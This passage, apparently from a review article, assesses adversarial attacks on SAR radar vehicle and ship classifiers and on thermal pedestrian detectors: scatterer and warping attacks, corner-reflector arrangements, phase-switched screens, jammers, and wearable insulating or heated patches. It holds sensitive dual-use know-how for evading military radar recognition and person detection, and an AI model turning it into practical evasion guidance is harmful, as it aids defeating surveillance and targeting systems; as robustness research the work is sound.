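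Another test by Peng and colleagues, which allowed only one type of scatterer at a time, affects how to read the 87.2%. Single edges and other long scatterers, which spread across several pixels, fooled the networks 57.5% of the time on average, about 35 percentage points more often than point-like ones. Corner reflectors, which most researchers have in mind for a real attack, are point-like.

The other test allowed the scatterer to be brighter than the vehicle. Software commonly rescales each SAR image so that its brightest pixel has the value 1, so a very bright point darkens everything else. On a sample of 100 images, a single scatterer no brighter than the vehicle's brightest point fooled the networks 45.6% of the time. Allowing it an extra 0.5 decibels, about 6% in amplitude, raised the rate to 69.0%, and an extra 1.5 decibels raised it to 79.3%. Part of this success depends on the rescaling,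 and a system that scaled its images against a fixed reference would not darken the vehicle in this way.

### Scatterers in the shadow

SMGAA starts its search with scatterers on the vehicle or in its radar shadow, because those regions reveal the vehicle's shape. In *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) argue against placing scatterers in the shadow, because almost none of the radar pulse reaches the ground there and the shadow moves when the radar views the vehicle from another direction. An object tall enough to rise above the shadow could reflect the beam, but the scattering model is two-dimensional and can't show whether that would work.

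Ye and colleagues designed a variant, the On-Target Scatterer Attack (OTSA), that adds a reward for keeping every scatterer on the vehicle. They compared it with SMGAA on 100 images and nine classifiers, after deleting every scatterer that lay off the vehicle, and reported much higher success for OTSA. The comparison favours OTSA because SMGAA does not restrict scatterers to the vehicle, so the deletion removed some that its attacks depended on.

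Brignac and colleagues provide a better test because they ran both attacks in full against the same classifier. OTSA left accuracy at 59% with one scatterer, 34% with two and 31% with three, which is two to five percentage points higher than under SMGAA. Moving the scatterers out of the shadow therefore weakens the attack only slightly. The objection is right about the physics, but placing scatterers in the shadow doesn't explain SMGAA's success.

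However, OTSA makes the calculated image less reliable by putting scatterers on the vehicle, where radar pulses can reach them. Both attacks add amplitudes and ignore phase. This matters little in a dark shadow, where there is hardly any existing echo for the new one to combine with. On the vehicle the existing echoes are strong, and a real scatterer might dim the pixels that the program brightened.

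### Warping the image

The 2026 attack *SRAW* (Space-Reweighted Adversarial Warping) moves parts of the image instead of adding anything to it. *SRAW-Attack* divides the image into a three-by-three grid, puts a control point at the centre of each cell, and uses the network's gradient to choose how to shift the nine points. A thin-plate spline moves the pixels between the points smoothly, as if the image were printed on a thin, flexible sheet. Because the central cell contains the vehicle, its point may move only a short distance, while the eight outer points may move farther.

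The researchers tested SRAW on eight networks with accuracies between 96% and 99.7%. With full knowledge of each network, SRAW reached an average fooling rate of 78.62%, compared with 74.11% for the best of eight rival attacks. This ranking holds only for the settings they chose. C&W reached 69.62% in their tests but 99.8% when Peng and colleagues ran it with no limit on the size of the change.

Because the warp is smooth, it survives processing that removes finer changes. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, reduced SRAW's success rate against the ResNet network from 81.73% to 78.60%, and PGD's from 79.13% to 46.24%.

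The claim that SRAW is harder to notice has weaker support. SRAW had the best LPIPS score of the nine attacks, 0.293 against 0.344 for PGD. It also narrowly led on structural similarity, which equals 1 for identical images, with 0.572 against 0.563 for C&W. PGD and three other attacks did better on a third measure, based on the average squared change per pixel. LPIPS and structural similarity were designed for photographs, and the researchers did not ask radar analysts which images looked wrong.

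*SRAW-Attack* also reports that a classifier's attention was more concentrated on the background than on the vehicle. The evidence is a set of heatmaps made with Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an image whose features most increase a class's score. Heatmaps can illustrate reliance on the background, but neither they nor the attack's success measures how strong that reliance is. The attack generally worked better when the researchers let either region move further, and a smooth warp that pulls on the outer points also bends the area around the vehicle.

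### A weak network or a narrow data set?

A sceptic could accept all these numbers but attribute them more to flaws in the MSTAR dataset than to weaknesses in radar recognition. The networks may have memorised one patch of grass for each vehicle, in which case almost any disturbance would confuse them.

Li and colleagues found that the background contributed more than the vehicle in four of the eight networks they measured, which supports the SRAW heatmaps for some networks but not for all. They traced part of the background's contribution to the ratio between a vehicle's average brightness and that of its surroundings, which differs from class to class and follows the same pattern in the training and test images. When they randomised this ratio, networks relied less on the background, though large ones still memorised its texture.

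Crude changes to the background also greatly reduce accuracy. Shaya cites an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which accuracy fell to 50–60% when they swapped the background of the test images. In another, Belloni and colleagues erased the background, and a trained classifier's accuracy fell from 98% to 33%. Neither team optimised its change to fool a network, yet swapping the background did about as much harm as one carefully computed scatterer did to the classifier of Brignac and colleagues. *Background Debiased SAR Target Recognition via Causal Interventional Regularizer* (2023) reports that accuracy falls steadily as the background becomes more intense.

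The errors also follow a pattern. Peng and colleagues found that SMGAA made networks mistake each class mainly for two to five others, and that these were similar across networks. Different attacks usually made networks mistake the D7 bulldozer for the same truck, anti-aircraft vehicle or tank. This suggests that the data set shapes the errors, although the vehicles may simply look alike in radar images.

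Peng and colleagues started the search for a single scatterer in different parts of the image. Starting in the background gave a fooling rate of 20.9%, compared with 45.6% for the vehicle and its shadow. The sceptic's explanation wrongly predicts that the grass should be the best place to attack. A network can still use the background as a clue to the class, even if a bright point near the vehicle fools it more easily.

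How much a network relies on the background also depends on how it was built and trained. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), the researchers trained a tensor network, a type of classifier that borrows its structure from quantum physics, on eight MSTAR classes. Its most informative features lay mostly on the vehicle. They then trained it on images with unaltered vehicles but a false clue in the background: noise that differed by class. It scored 99.86% on images with the clue and 82.18% on clean ones, so it had learned to use the clue without depending on it entirely.

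A larger data set does not remove the problem by itself. When Shaya blanked out the vehicles in ATRNet-STAR, which covers several scenes, a network still named 63.3% of them correctly, compared with 2.5% for guessing. SARATR-X, a network first trained on about 180,000 SAR images, correctly named 79.2% of the missing vehicles in the grass frames of MSTAR, about six points more than a network first trained on photographs.

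The most direct test would train one network on whole images and another on the vehicle alone, then attack both. Neither Peng and colleagues nor *SRAW-Attack* did this. If the second network resisted the attack, the sceptic would be largely right. It probably would not resist well, because the same methods defeat photograph classifiers trained on far larger and more varied collections, and because thousands of tiny changes can add up against any background. MSTAR's narrowness probably inflates the fooling rates and affects which errors appear, but it is unlikely to cause the weakness.

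### Changes computed after the image exists

A digital attack proves that a network's output can depend on differences that should not matter. It also shows what an intruder could do by altering the image on its way from the radar to the network, which gives defenders a useful worst case. Peng and colleagues also used their scatterers to train a more resistant network.

Attacks on pixels prove much less about a vehicle in a field than about a digital image. Nobody can move the grass around a tank to match a computed warp, and *SRAW-Attack* says physical use remains "challenging", though it mentions deceptive jamming as a possible route. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), which mainly studies attacks prepared on synthetic images, describes two ways to turn a pixel change into a real signal. One is to reproduce the change with a jamming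 device, such as a screen that alters the phase of its reflections. The other is to restrict the change to scattering centres, as SMGAA does.

SMGAA still needs the finished image, including its speckle, and designs a new set of scatterers for that image alone. Its 87.2% success rate therefore assumes an attacker who has the network, knows exactly what the radar recorded and can then go back and change the scene. Someone on the ground has to place the objects before the radar arrives, usually without knowing its direction.

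## From radar images to reflectors and absorbers on the ground

As Ye and colleagues note, putting an object beside a target is more practical than breaking into a radar to edit its images. It is still difficult, because the object has to produce a useful change in an image that the radar has not yet formed.

### From the ground to the pixel

Ruan and colleagues classify attacks by the stage of radar imaging at which they act. Digital attacks and the SMGAA attack of Peng and colleagues change the finished image. A physical attack has to act earlier, by changing how the scene reflects the pulse or by adding a signal to the echo, and the attacker has no control over the software processing that follows.

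A single reflector returns an echo of every pulse used to form the image. Lemeire and colleagues simulate an aircraft that flies at 50 m/s and sends 1,200 pulses a second. To reach a resolution of 0.3 m at a range of 5 km, the aircraft must fly 260 m, which takes 5.2 seconds and about 6,200 pulses. The simulated processor combines the echoes into one bright spot about as wide as the resolution and keeps the side lobes to about 3% of the peak amplitude. The attacker can choose where the spot falls but, unlike PGD, cannot set its pixels individually.

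Darkening a pixel is harder than brightening it. A typical digital attack does both, but a reflector adds an echo, which darkens a pixel only where it arrives out of step with the echo already there. Suppose a reflector and a bright point on the vehicle lie 10 cm apart across the radar's line of sight, and their echoes cancel. If the radar moves 4.5 degrees around the vehicle, the difference between the two round trips changes by 1.6 cm, half a wavelength at 9.6 GHz, and the echoes reinforce each other. The cancellation starts to fail even within the 3 degrees the radar travels to form a single image.

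The viewing direction also changes the layout of the whole image. A reflector on the near side of a tank in one image is on the far side when the radar looks from the opposite direction. A digital attack can compute a new pattern for each image, but a reflector or absorber on the ground has to work in all of them.

### Adding, removing and reshaping echoes

Most simulated attacks use corner reflectors, which are cheap, need no power and make a bright spot in a predictable place. Zhang and colleagues at RAND estimate that a reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross-section of 500 m², enough to obscure nearby objects. Its strongest echo covers only a narrow cone, but a weaker one covers about a quarter of a circle, so four reflectors facing different ways can cover every compass direction.

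An absorbing surface turns part of the radar pulse into heat, which dims whatever it covers and could remove a scattering centre that the network relies on. It has little effect on ground that is already dark. Many bright points come from pulses that bounce between two or three surfaces, so treating one of those surfaces can dim the whole point. *SAR-PATT* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2024) cites Ma and colleagues, who argue that covering only part of a target with absorbing material can mislead a network. The RAND team left absorbing paint out of its analysis without testing it, because it considered the paint too expensive for objects on the ground.

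A modulating surface changes the phase of the radar pulse it reflects. SAR software uses phase and frequency to work out where an echo came from, so this change makes part of the echo appear where there is no object. The frequency of a chirp rises steadily, so an echo with a shifted frequency looks like one that arrived earlier or later. With the chirp that Lemeire and colleagues simulate, which sweeps 591 MHz in 5 microseconds, a 1 MHz shift looks like a 1.3 m change in range. A surface that keeps switching the phase back and forth therefore produces copies of itself on either side of its true position.

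Two simulated attacks by Lemeire and colleagues come closest to building a pixel pattern. SAR-PeGA, from 2023, searches for the sequence of phase changes whose effect on the image is closest to a digital attack pattern computed in advance. MIGAA, from 2024, uses phase-switched screens, which are surfaces with an electronically controlled reflection. These surfaces need power and control electronics, and the attacker has to know the radar's waveform because it affects where the screens' copies of the echo appear in the image. If the radar swept the same band in half the time, the copies would appear at half the distance from the screen. A transmitter can also add false echoes. In *An Active Jammer-Based Adversarial Attack Method Against SAR Automatic Target Recognition*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues report an average success rate of 90.88% with simulated false echoes.

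Ruan and colleagues tested several changes in a simulation of a T-72 tank. Adding a corner reflector fooled the network 12.2% of the time. Changing how strongly the reflector's surface acts as a mirror raised this to 15.6%, while changing how strongly it scatters in all directions gave 72.2% and changing its roughness gave 85.6%. These results suggest that how a surface reflects can matter much more than the presence of an extra object, though the percentages are consistent with a test on only 90 images. The simulator also accepts any roughness value, but building the reflector would require finding a material that behaves that way.

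### Reflectors for a radar on an unknown path

Lemeire and colleagues, who first posted their paper in November 2025, looked for a single arrangement of reflectors that works from every direction. Their method, SAIPAS, describes each reflector by its position on the ground and its upward tilt. The reflectors face evenly spaced compass directions, so one further number fixes the directions of all of them. Four reflectors therefore take 13 numbers. The method searches for the arrangement Θ that maximises

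(1/N) Σ L(f(Xₙ + R(Θ, vₙ)), y)

Here Xₙ is a real MSTAR image of the vehicle from direction vₙ, and R is the simulated radar image of the reflectors from the same direction. As before, f is the network, L the loss and y the true label. The sum runs over N directions. Because the loss is an average, an arrangement that disrupts recognition from one direction but has no effect from the others scores badly.

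To obtain R, the program calculates each reflector's echo of each pulse in a simulated flight. It traces 15 paths within the reflector: three with one bounce, six with two and six with three. It then focuses the echoes into an image with the range-Doppler algorithm, a standard SAR method, and adds the result to the real image.

Adding the spots in the right place requires the vehicle's exact position, which MSTAR doesn't record. Lemeire and colleagues rotated all the images of a vehicle to the same heading, averaged them and drew a rectangle around the bright area. They then fitted a rectangle of the same size to each image, favouring positions with bright pixels on the side facing the radar. Without true positions to compare with, they checked the fit by eye.

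The search uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with random arrangements and repeatedly combines and alters the better ones. The researchers gave the algorithm images about 10 degrees apart and tested the result on the remaining images. The table gives the average fooling rates, in per cent, for an attacker with full knowledge of the network.

| Reflectors | Arrangement | What the attacker knows of the radar's direction | Fooling rate |
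|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Computed | Nothing | 40.7 |
| 4 | Computed | Nothing | 69.1 |
| 8 | Computed | Nothing | 82.2 |
| 4 | Random | Nothing | 7.4 |
| 1 | Computed | Within 45 degrees | 47.3 |
| 1 | Computed | Exact direction | Up to 99.2 |

Three reflectors leave about a quarter of all directions uncovered, but this explains only part of the drop from 69.1%, because a 69.1% fooling rate over the other three quarters would still give about 52% overall. With eight reflectors, the radar sees at least two from any direction. This raises the fooling rate, but it also takes more work and creates more bright spots that someone could notice.

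The bottom row shows how much the earlier simulated attacks gained from assuming a known direction. The 99.2% comes from the image used in the search, not from an unseen view.

The rate also depends on how well the search method works. With the same number of trials, a first version of the genetic algorithm reached 63.6%, two other evolutionary methods about 48%, and a fourth method 35.0%. In another test, the program chose each reflector's compass direction freely instead of spacing the reflectors evenly, and the rate fell from 69.1% to 47.3%. The free search includes every evenly spaced arrangement, so its best solution must be at least as good, but the program failed to find it. A better search might therefore beat 69.1% within this simulation.

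The 7.4% for random placement shows that the network doesn't fail whenever a new bright spot appears. Lemeire and colleagues conclude that the attack exploits a real weakness in the network. But their random positions can fall anywhere in the scene, and the vehicle covers only a few per cent of it, so most random reflectors probably land on open grass. The gap between 7.4% and 69.1% therefore combines the effect of being close to the vehicle with the effect of exact position. Testing random positions close to the vehicle would separate the two.

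### Assumptions behind the 69.1%

SAIPAS removes one unrealistic assumption but keeps several others. The attacker still needs radar images of the same vehicle on the same ground, taken from all around it. Getting these images for a tank in the field would require a similar radar or a very good simulator. The attack is weaker with fewer images, and its fooling rate was 37.0% when the views were 90 degrees apart.

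The test also covers compass directions much better than depression angles, which measure how steeply the radar looks down. Seven of the ten MSTAR classes have images only at 15 and 17 degrees, while the other three also have images at steeper angles, up to 45 degrees. For most of the vehicles, the results therefore do not show whether the arrangement would work against a radar that looks down more steeply.

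The attacker must also know the radar's specifications. Lemeire and colleagues took the frequency, bandwidth and range from the MSTAR records, but had to estimate the pulse length, the aircraft's speed and the pulse rate from similar radars. A real reflector could also be considerably brighter or dimmer than they assumed, and they would have to measure one beside a real vehicle to find out.

The network had probably trained on most of the images used in the attack test. The researchers trained it on 70% of MSTAR, then took images for the attack from the full set because they needed closely spaced views. This could bias the fooling rate in either direction. A network tends to be more confident on its training images, which makes it harder to fool, but if it has memorised a patch of grass, a new bright spot there may cause it to misclassify the image.

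Adding the reflectors' image to the vehicle's image is a reasonable approximation as long as both images keep their phase. As Lemeire and colleagues describe the method, the processor discards phase in the last step of producing the reflectors' image, so simple addition is no longer exact. As with OTSA, the error matters most on the vehicle. The simulation also omits bounces between the reflector and the hull, which could create new bright points or strengthen existing ones.

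The simulation also omits radar shadows. At a depression angle of 15 degrees, a vehicle 2.5 m high casts a shadow more than 9 m long. A low reflector behind the vehicle would receive almost none of the pulse, but in the simulation it reflects the pulse as if the vehicle were not there. Lemeire and colleagues acknowledge that this may exaggerate how many directions the reflectors cover.

The attacker would face practical problems even if the simulation were perfect. The program assumes that every reflector is positioned and angled exactly as planned. It doesn't check whether a reflector's position would block moving parts or sensors on the vehicle. If the vehicle moves relative to its background, the arrangement no longer fits and someone has to realign it.

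### Obvious reflectors and a defender who adapts

Zhang and colleagues tested a much cruder attack in 2022. They trained a RetinaNet detector to find MSTAR vehicles pasted into larger radar scenes and name each vehicle's type. This is harder than labelling a vehicle already centred in an image, and the detector's mean average precision (mAP) was 57%. They then added the calculated echo of a one-foot reflector to the centre of each vehicle, which lowered mAP to 32%. When they placed reflectors at random in the scene instead, mAP stayed at 57%.

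The attack stopped working once the defender knew about it. After the team retrained the detector on images in which a reflector covered the centre of the vehicle, its mAP on such images rose to 56%. The detector had learned to recognise the vehicle from the parts around the bright spot.

This is encouraging for defenders, but the detector was retrained and tested on the same reflector. An attacker might succeed again by moving the reflectors or adding more. The team looked for better positions for three reflectors. An existing search method kept getting stuck, so the team tried every position on a few images and found that the reflectors worked best close together near a single vehicle. It did not report how well the retrained detector performed against such arrangements. It expected that larger reflectors could hide a vehicle completely, but did not test this.

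The simulation also combines MSTAR images, taken by a 9.6 GHz radar in the X band, with a reflector echo that the team calculated for the higher-frequency Ku band. A reflector's echo grows with the square of the frequency, so the same reflector would be dimmer at 9.6 GHz. The size of the drop from 57% to 32% is therefore less reliable than its direction.

Both simulations suggest that a randomly placed reflector does very little, but their numbers are otherwise not comparable. The RAND team tested whether a cheap, obvious reflector would stop software from finding and naming a vehicle, and whether a defender could recover. Lemeire and colleagues measured how often the best arrangement they could find would change the label of a vehicle that the software had already located, with a defender who never reacts. Their fooling rate also measures something different from RAND's mAP.

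Neither the RAND result nor the SAIPAS result, therefore, shows whether retraining would defeat SAIPAS. An experiment could settle this by retraining a network on SAIPAS images, computing a new arrangement against the retrained network and repeating the cycle several times. If the fooling rate stayed near 69%, RAND's confidence in retraining would be misplaced. If it fell toward the 7.4% achieved by random placement, each arrangement would be useful only until the defender noticed it.

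### Changing the vehicle's own echo

Luo and colleagues report a much higher figure than either study, an average fooling rate of up to 97.87% "in the physical world". By this they mean a simulation in RaySAR, a program that traces radar rays through a computer model of a vehicle. The attack changes how strongly different parts of the vehicle's surface scatter the pulse, without adding objects.

The model's surface consists of triangles, each with its own scattering coefficient between 0 and 1. The program alters the strengths of the simulated scattering points until the network mislabels the image. It then finds the triangle behind each altered point and adjusts its coefficient until the simulated echo is as close as possible to the computed one. The match is imperfect because a large triangle can produce several scattering points but has only one coefficient.

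The 97.87% fooling rate is the average over six networks for a car, the easiest of three targets. For a jeep, the average was 67.02%. When Luo and colleagues changed the scattering points directly, without matching them to triangles, the averages rose to 99.02% for the car and 77.14% for the jeep. The researchers link the fooling rate to the number and size of the triangles in the target's computer model. The car's model had the most triangles and the jeep's had the fewest. The result therefore depends partly on how detailed the computer model is, which is unrelated to how hard a real jeep is to disguise.

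The networks in this study also classify an unusual mix of images. No public set of suitable computer models existed, so Luo and colleagues added simulated images of a car, a jeep and a van to ten classes of real MSTAR images, and attacked only the simulated vehicles. A network can probably distinguish simulated images from real ones by features unrelated to the vehicle, and nobody knows how those features affect the attack.

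Luo and colleagues suggest carrying out the attack on a real vehicle with absorbing materials where the echo should be weaker and corner reflectors where it should be stronger, but they did not test either. An absorber would have to reduce the echo by the right amount at each of many small patches. A corner reflector is a separate object that reflects more strongly in some directions than others, so adding one is different from brightening a piece of the surface. Lemeire and colleagues add that RaySAR needs material-property data, which are scarce.

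The program also appears to compute a separate set of coefficients for each view. The fooling rates hardly changed when the researchers rotated the vehicles through a full circle and tried five imaging angles between 19 and 27 degrees. This suggests the method can find a solution from almost any direction, but not that one coating would work from all of them. Luo and colleagues leave multi-view attacks to future research. *SAR-AE-SFP*, by Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), also alters a target's reflection and scattering coefficients in a simulator.

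*Amplitude Modulation-Guided Adversarial Example Generation Method for SAR Imagery* (2026) describes an attack that keeps its scattering centres on the target and limits their strength to what the radar can record. It fooled ten networks 35.81% of the time on average, a much lower rate than scattering-centre attacks with looser limits. The researchers used simulated echoes to check that the changes would survive image formation. The networks and limits differ from those in other studies, so the low figure does not prove that realism weakens attacks, but it does show that attacks that respect physical limits do not always achieve high fooling rates.

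In 2026, Zhang, Qin and Wang tried to hide ships from a detector by making them dimmer. Their program places a patch over each ship and subtracts the patch's values from the pixels beneath it. It sets the patch's average brightness to a fixed fraction of the brightness of the area it covers. While searching for the patch, it also rotates, crops and brightens the images at random so that the patch does not depend on one exact version of an image.

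The researchers tested the patch on 100 images with YOLOv5-M, a widely used type of detector, and gave the attacker full knowledge of it. They measured performance with mAP50, which counts a box as correct if it overlaps the true one by at least half. They report a fall from 97.9% to 37.2% in their table, but give the starting value as 96.7% in their text. The detector still found most of the ships, although the share it missed rose from 4.0% to 41.3%. False alarms rose from about one in every 23 images to one per image.

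The best of three older patch attacks reduced mAP50 only to 64.0%, but the comparison favours the new patch. Zhang, Qin and Wang used the ships' true positions to place their own patch but placed the older ones at random. A fairer test would place all four on the ships.

The larger problem is producing a signal that darkens pixels. The researchers envisage a jammer whose signal would combine with the ship's echo to dim the image. Suppose the ship's echo in one pixel has an amplitude of 1 and the patch requires 0.7. The jammer has to add a signal of amplitude 0.3 exactly half a cycle out of phase with the echo. If its phase is wrong by a quarter of a cycle, the combined amplitude is √(1² + 0.3²), or about 1.04, and the pixel becomes slightly brighter. At 9.6 GHz, a quarter of a cycle is about 8 mm of path, while a roll of one degree moves the top of a 10 m mast by about 17 cm.

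The jammer would have to get the phase right for every pixel under the patch. Zhang, Qin and Wang say that barrage jamming, which floods the radar with noise, inspired their approach, but noise with random phase adds energy on average instead of removing it. An absorbing surface would remove energy without having to match phase, but it would have to reproduce the patch's pattern and could not change it for each image. The experiment is good evidence that a detector depends on the brightness pattern of a ship, but weak evidence that a jammer could change that pattern as the attack requires.

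### A test with a real radar

No end-to-end flight test of a physical attack on a radar recognition network appears to have been published by December 2026. Such a test would place reflectors or absorbers around a real vehicle in a computed arrangement, image the vehicle from the air, and give the images to a network. A military could have done this in secret. The test needs no new technology. Engineers already use corner reflectors to check the quality of SAR images, and Lemeire and colleagues base their reflector calculations on a model that agrees well with measurements.

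A useful test would start with flights over the vehicle without reflectors, to measure how often the network fails anyway and how much its output changes between passes. The network must not have been trained on images of the test site. Otherwise the result could depend on background grass the network has memorised, as results on MSTAR may.

The team placing the reflectors would have to finish before the radar flies and should not know its route. The test would also need comparison flights with the same number of reflectors placed randomly near the vehicle. If random placement worked nearly as well, adversarial calculations would be unnecessary, and defenders could concentrate on bright clutter in general.

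The images would also show whether the simulation is accurate. For each direction, researchers could compare the predicted brightness and position of each spot with the recorded values, and look for spots that only a bounce between reflector and hull could explain. They could then move or turn the reflectors slightly to see how much error the attack tolerates. If an error of a few centimetres made the attack fail, a crew in the field would have little chance of making it work. Researchers could also test the attack on slopes, on wet ground and at different depression angles.

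Researchers would need many separate flights or sites because images from neighbouring angles are nearly identical. If the true fooling rate were 69%, measuring it to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence would take about 80 independent images. A much smaller trial could still distinguish a rate of 69% from one of 7%.

The test should cover the whole system as well as the classifier. Software would first have to find the vehicle in a wide scene, and the reflectors might make that easier. Analysts unaware of the attack could then review the images to see whether they notice the bright spots or correct the label. Finally, the defenders could retrain the network on some of the recorded images and try it against a new arrangement on another flight, which would test RAND's claim about retraining with real data.

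## Heated, cooled and insulating patches worn by people

Researchers have been testing thermal patches on people with real cameras since 2021. The usual aim is to make a pedestrian detector miss the person wearing the patch. These tests require only a thermal camera, a few volunteers and a detector that anyone can download, so no aircraft is needed. However, most of the volunteers stood less than 10 m from the camera, and the tests used civilian detectors trained on street scenes.

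### A board of light bulbs

In visible light, an attacker can compute a patch pixel by pixel and print it. In *Fooling thermal infrared pedestrian detectors in real world using small bulbs*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2021) began by trying the same approach on thermal images. They attacked YOLOv3, a fast detector from 2018 that they had retrained on thermal images of streets and highways in California. In digital tests, the patch lowered the detector's average precision by 74.57%. The team abandoned it because its light and dark pixels were scattered like noise, and a printer cannot reproduce such a pattern as heat.

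They turned instead to small light bulbs on a board that a person holds in front of their body. In a thermal image, a lit bulb is a bright spot that fades smoothly outward. Its brightness above the background closely follows a bell curve:

g(x, y) = s · exp(−((x − p)² + (y − q)²) / 2w²)

Here (p, q) is the centre of the spot, s its peak brightness and w its width. The bulbs fixed s and w, so the program only had to choose the centres. This meant almost a thousand times fewer numbers than in the pixel patch, yet average precision still dropped by 64.12%, compared with 74.57% for the pixel patch.

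For the physical test, "several people" walked the same path three times, once with the bulbs, once with a blank board of the same size and once with neither. The team recorded 20 videos, half of them indoors, at distances of 3 to 15 m and angles of up to 45 degrees to either side. The bulbs lowered average precision by 34.48% and the blank board by 14.91%. Judging by the blank board, which also hid part of the body, more than two-fifths of the bulbs' effect had nothing to do with their pattern.

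The bulb board showed that a physical thermal attack is possible, but it was a poor way to hide because it faced only one direction and the person had to carry a panel of lit bulbs.

### Why thermal patterns are coarse

Heat flows sideways from the warm parts of a pattern to the cool parts, so a sharp edge in the design becomes a gradual one on the surface. In a thin sheet, the edge spreads over a distance of roughly

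√(kd / h)

where k is the sheet's thermal conductivity, d its thickness and h the heat that each square metre loses per second for each degree of temperature difference. For cloth 2 mm thick, with k = 0.05 W/(m·K) and h = 10 W/(m²·K), this comes to about 3 mm. For a 1 mm sheet of aluminium, with k = 200 W/(m·K), it is about 14 cm. Cloth can therefore hold a much finer pattern than bare metal can.

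Powered devices have the same problem. In *AdvDisplay* (2025), Li, Wan and colleagues describe a panel of cells with adjustable temperatures and report that heat passing between neighbouring cells blurs the borders. Their program therefore penalises patterns with large temperature differences between neighbouring cells.

The camera removes more detail because each pixel averages out anything smaller than the area it covers. The camera that recorded the California street scenes has 640 pixels across a 45-degree view, so each pixel covers about 1 cm of a person at 8 m and about 4 cm at 30 m. The researchers also shrank the images to 416 pixels across before passing them to YOLOv3, which makes each pixel cover about 1.5 times that width.

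A thermal pattern also has few levels available, because a thermal image has only one value per pixel, with no colour to vary, and most materials offer just two states, such as insulated and uninsulated or heated and cooled. Camera sensitivity is not the limit, since most of the cameras in these tests can register differences of well under 0.1 °C. Restricting a digital patch to shades of grey does not solve this problem. *InfraPatch* (2026), which attacks AI models that interpret infrared images together with text, states that its grey patches do not model any thermal material.

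### Insulating clothing

Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Infrared Invisible Clothing*, wanted a wearable attack that worked from more than one side. Their pattern resembles a QR code, with each cell either insulated or left alone. Insulated cells look dark to the camera. Because the camera might see any part of the garment, the team repeated one small pattern across the whole cloth. While computing the pattern, they cropped it at random places and simulated the bending of cloth so that any piece would work.

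The team then compared four kinds of clothing by filming five volunteers as they turned on the spot 3, 5 and 7 m from the camera. Half of the 120 videos were shot indoors. The table gives the percentage drop in YOLOv3's average precision from a perfect score.

| Clothing | Digital | Physical |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 87.7 | 64.6 |
| Random pattern of the same kind | 57.9 | 28.3 |
| Insulated all over | 30.1 | 22.8 |
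| Ordinary | – | 4.0 |

The most informative comparison is with the garment insulated all over, which blocked more of the wearer's heat than the computed pattern did but was much worse at hiding the wearer. A uniformly cool torso still has the outline of a torso, with a warm head above it and warm legs below. The pattern probably works by breaking up that outline rather than by making the person colder. Results for an adversarial pattern are therefore weak evidence about ordinary thermal camouflage, and vice versa.

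A finer pattern, with two and a half times as many cells along each side, was less effective. The drop in the digital test was 83.4%, compared with 87.7% for the coarser pattern. The extra detail was probably lost when the program shrank the pattern to fit the people in the images, and it also gave the program more values to search through. Heat flow can't explain the difference, because the digital test involved no heat.

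The clothing worked best from the front and back and worst from the side, where less of the pattern is visible. When the wearer faced the camera, the detector missed them in more than 80% of frames between 3 and 7 m, and this rate dropped faster beyond 7 m. The clothing was conspicuous because the insulation was on the outside.

### From texture to size, shape and position

*HOTCOLD Block* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) made the attack less conspicuous by using warming and cooling patches that fit under clothing. Each patch appears in a thermal image as a plain light or dark block. An attacker can't draw a texture with these blocks, so a program sets their size, shape and position.

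The attack searches for a layout of blocks using particle swarm optimisation, which starts from many random layouts and repeatedly moves each one toward its own best version so far and the best layout found overall. The method needs the detector's confidence scores but not its internals. It suits blocks that are either present or absent, because such choices have no gradient to follow.

Against YOLOv5, a later detector of the same family, the optimised layout had a digital success rate of 40.4%, compared with 23.9% for blocks of the same size in random, non-overlapping positions. The advantage disappeared when larger and slightly more numerous blocks covered more of the body, with both layouts reaching 77.8%.

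The physical test produced only 112 images from eight videos, all shot in laboratory setups with the camera at most 4 m away. The detector missed the wearer more than 90% of the time at 1 and 2 m, but this rate fell to about 34% as the distance grew. The camera's low resolution of 160 × 120 pixels distorted the shapes of the blocks at longer distances. The attack also worked only from the front, because blocks on the chest disappear from view when the wearer turns.

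Shape alone can do a great deal. Wei, Yu and Huang (2023), in *Physically Adversarial Infrared Patches with Learnable Shapes and Locations*, used plain insulating material and let the program decide what to cover. They wrote the altered image as

x′ = (1 − M) · x + M · c

where x is the original image, c is the grey level of the insulation and M is a mask, equal to 1 where the patch covers the person and 0 elsewhere. The material fixes c, so only M remains to be chosen. The program looks for a mask that lowers the detector's highest confidence score, with penalties for covering too much and for scattering the covered pixels.

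The penalties changed the mask from a fine speckle that nobody could cut out into a compact patch, and reduced the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 only from 100% to 93.6%.

The team also tested shape and position separately and found that both matter. The computed shape fooled the detector 59.68% of the time in random positions, and ordinary shapes such as squares and triangles fooled it 54.16% of the time in the computed position. With neither the computed shape nor the computed position, the rate was 0%, though that may describe images without any patch.

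In front of a real camera, the patch succeeded in 94.67% of frames when the wearer stood indoors, 4 m away and facing the camera. Changing one condition at a time lowered the success rate to 83.38% at an angle of 30 degrees, 77.25% at 6 m, 76.70% with the wearer sitting and 87.70% outdoors. Each figure comes from about 200 frames, but these are closer to one observation than to 200 because they were taken from 20 seconds of video in which the wearer, apparently the same person throughout, barely moved.

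### More sides and more wearers

*Adversarial Infrared Blocks* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) describes AdvIB, an attack that uses warm and cool blocks attached to the front, side and back of the wearer. Three of the six researchers worked at the Chinese Academy of Military Science, though the attack targeted ordinary pedestrian detectors. In digital tests, AdvIB fooled YOLOv3 49.2% of the time. Random blocks of the same number and size fooled it 44.6% of the time, so the optimisation added 4.6 percentage points.

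The physical results look much better. The team tested 28 combinations of distance and angle, from 3.8 to 8.6 m and from directly in front to directly behind. Success ranged from 40.8% to 100% and averaged about 87%, but it varied erratically. At 5.4 m, it was 100% at 30 degrees and 45.8% at 60 degrees. Many of the percentages match samples of about 48 images, so a single awkward pose could have a large effect. The team did not repeat the physical test with random blocks, which is a serious gap because random blocks had done almost as well on the computer.

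At 8.6 m and 120 degrees, AdvIB had a success rate of 86.4%, yet the detector's average precision was 100%. Both can be true because average precision can include boxes with confidence scores below the detection threshold, and the detector had probably still put such a box on the wearer. Defenders might have been able to detect the person by lowering the threshold, but with more false alarms elsewhere.

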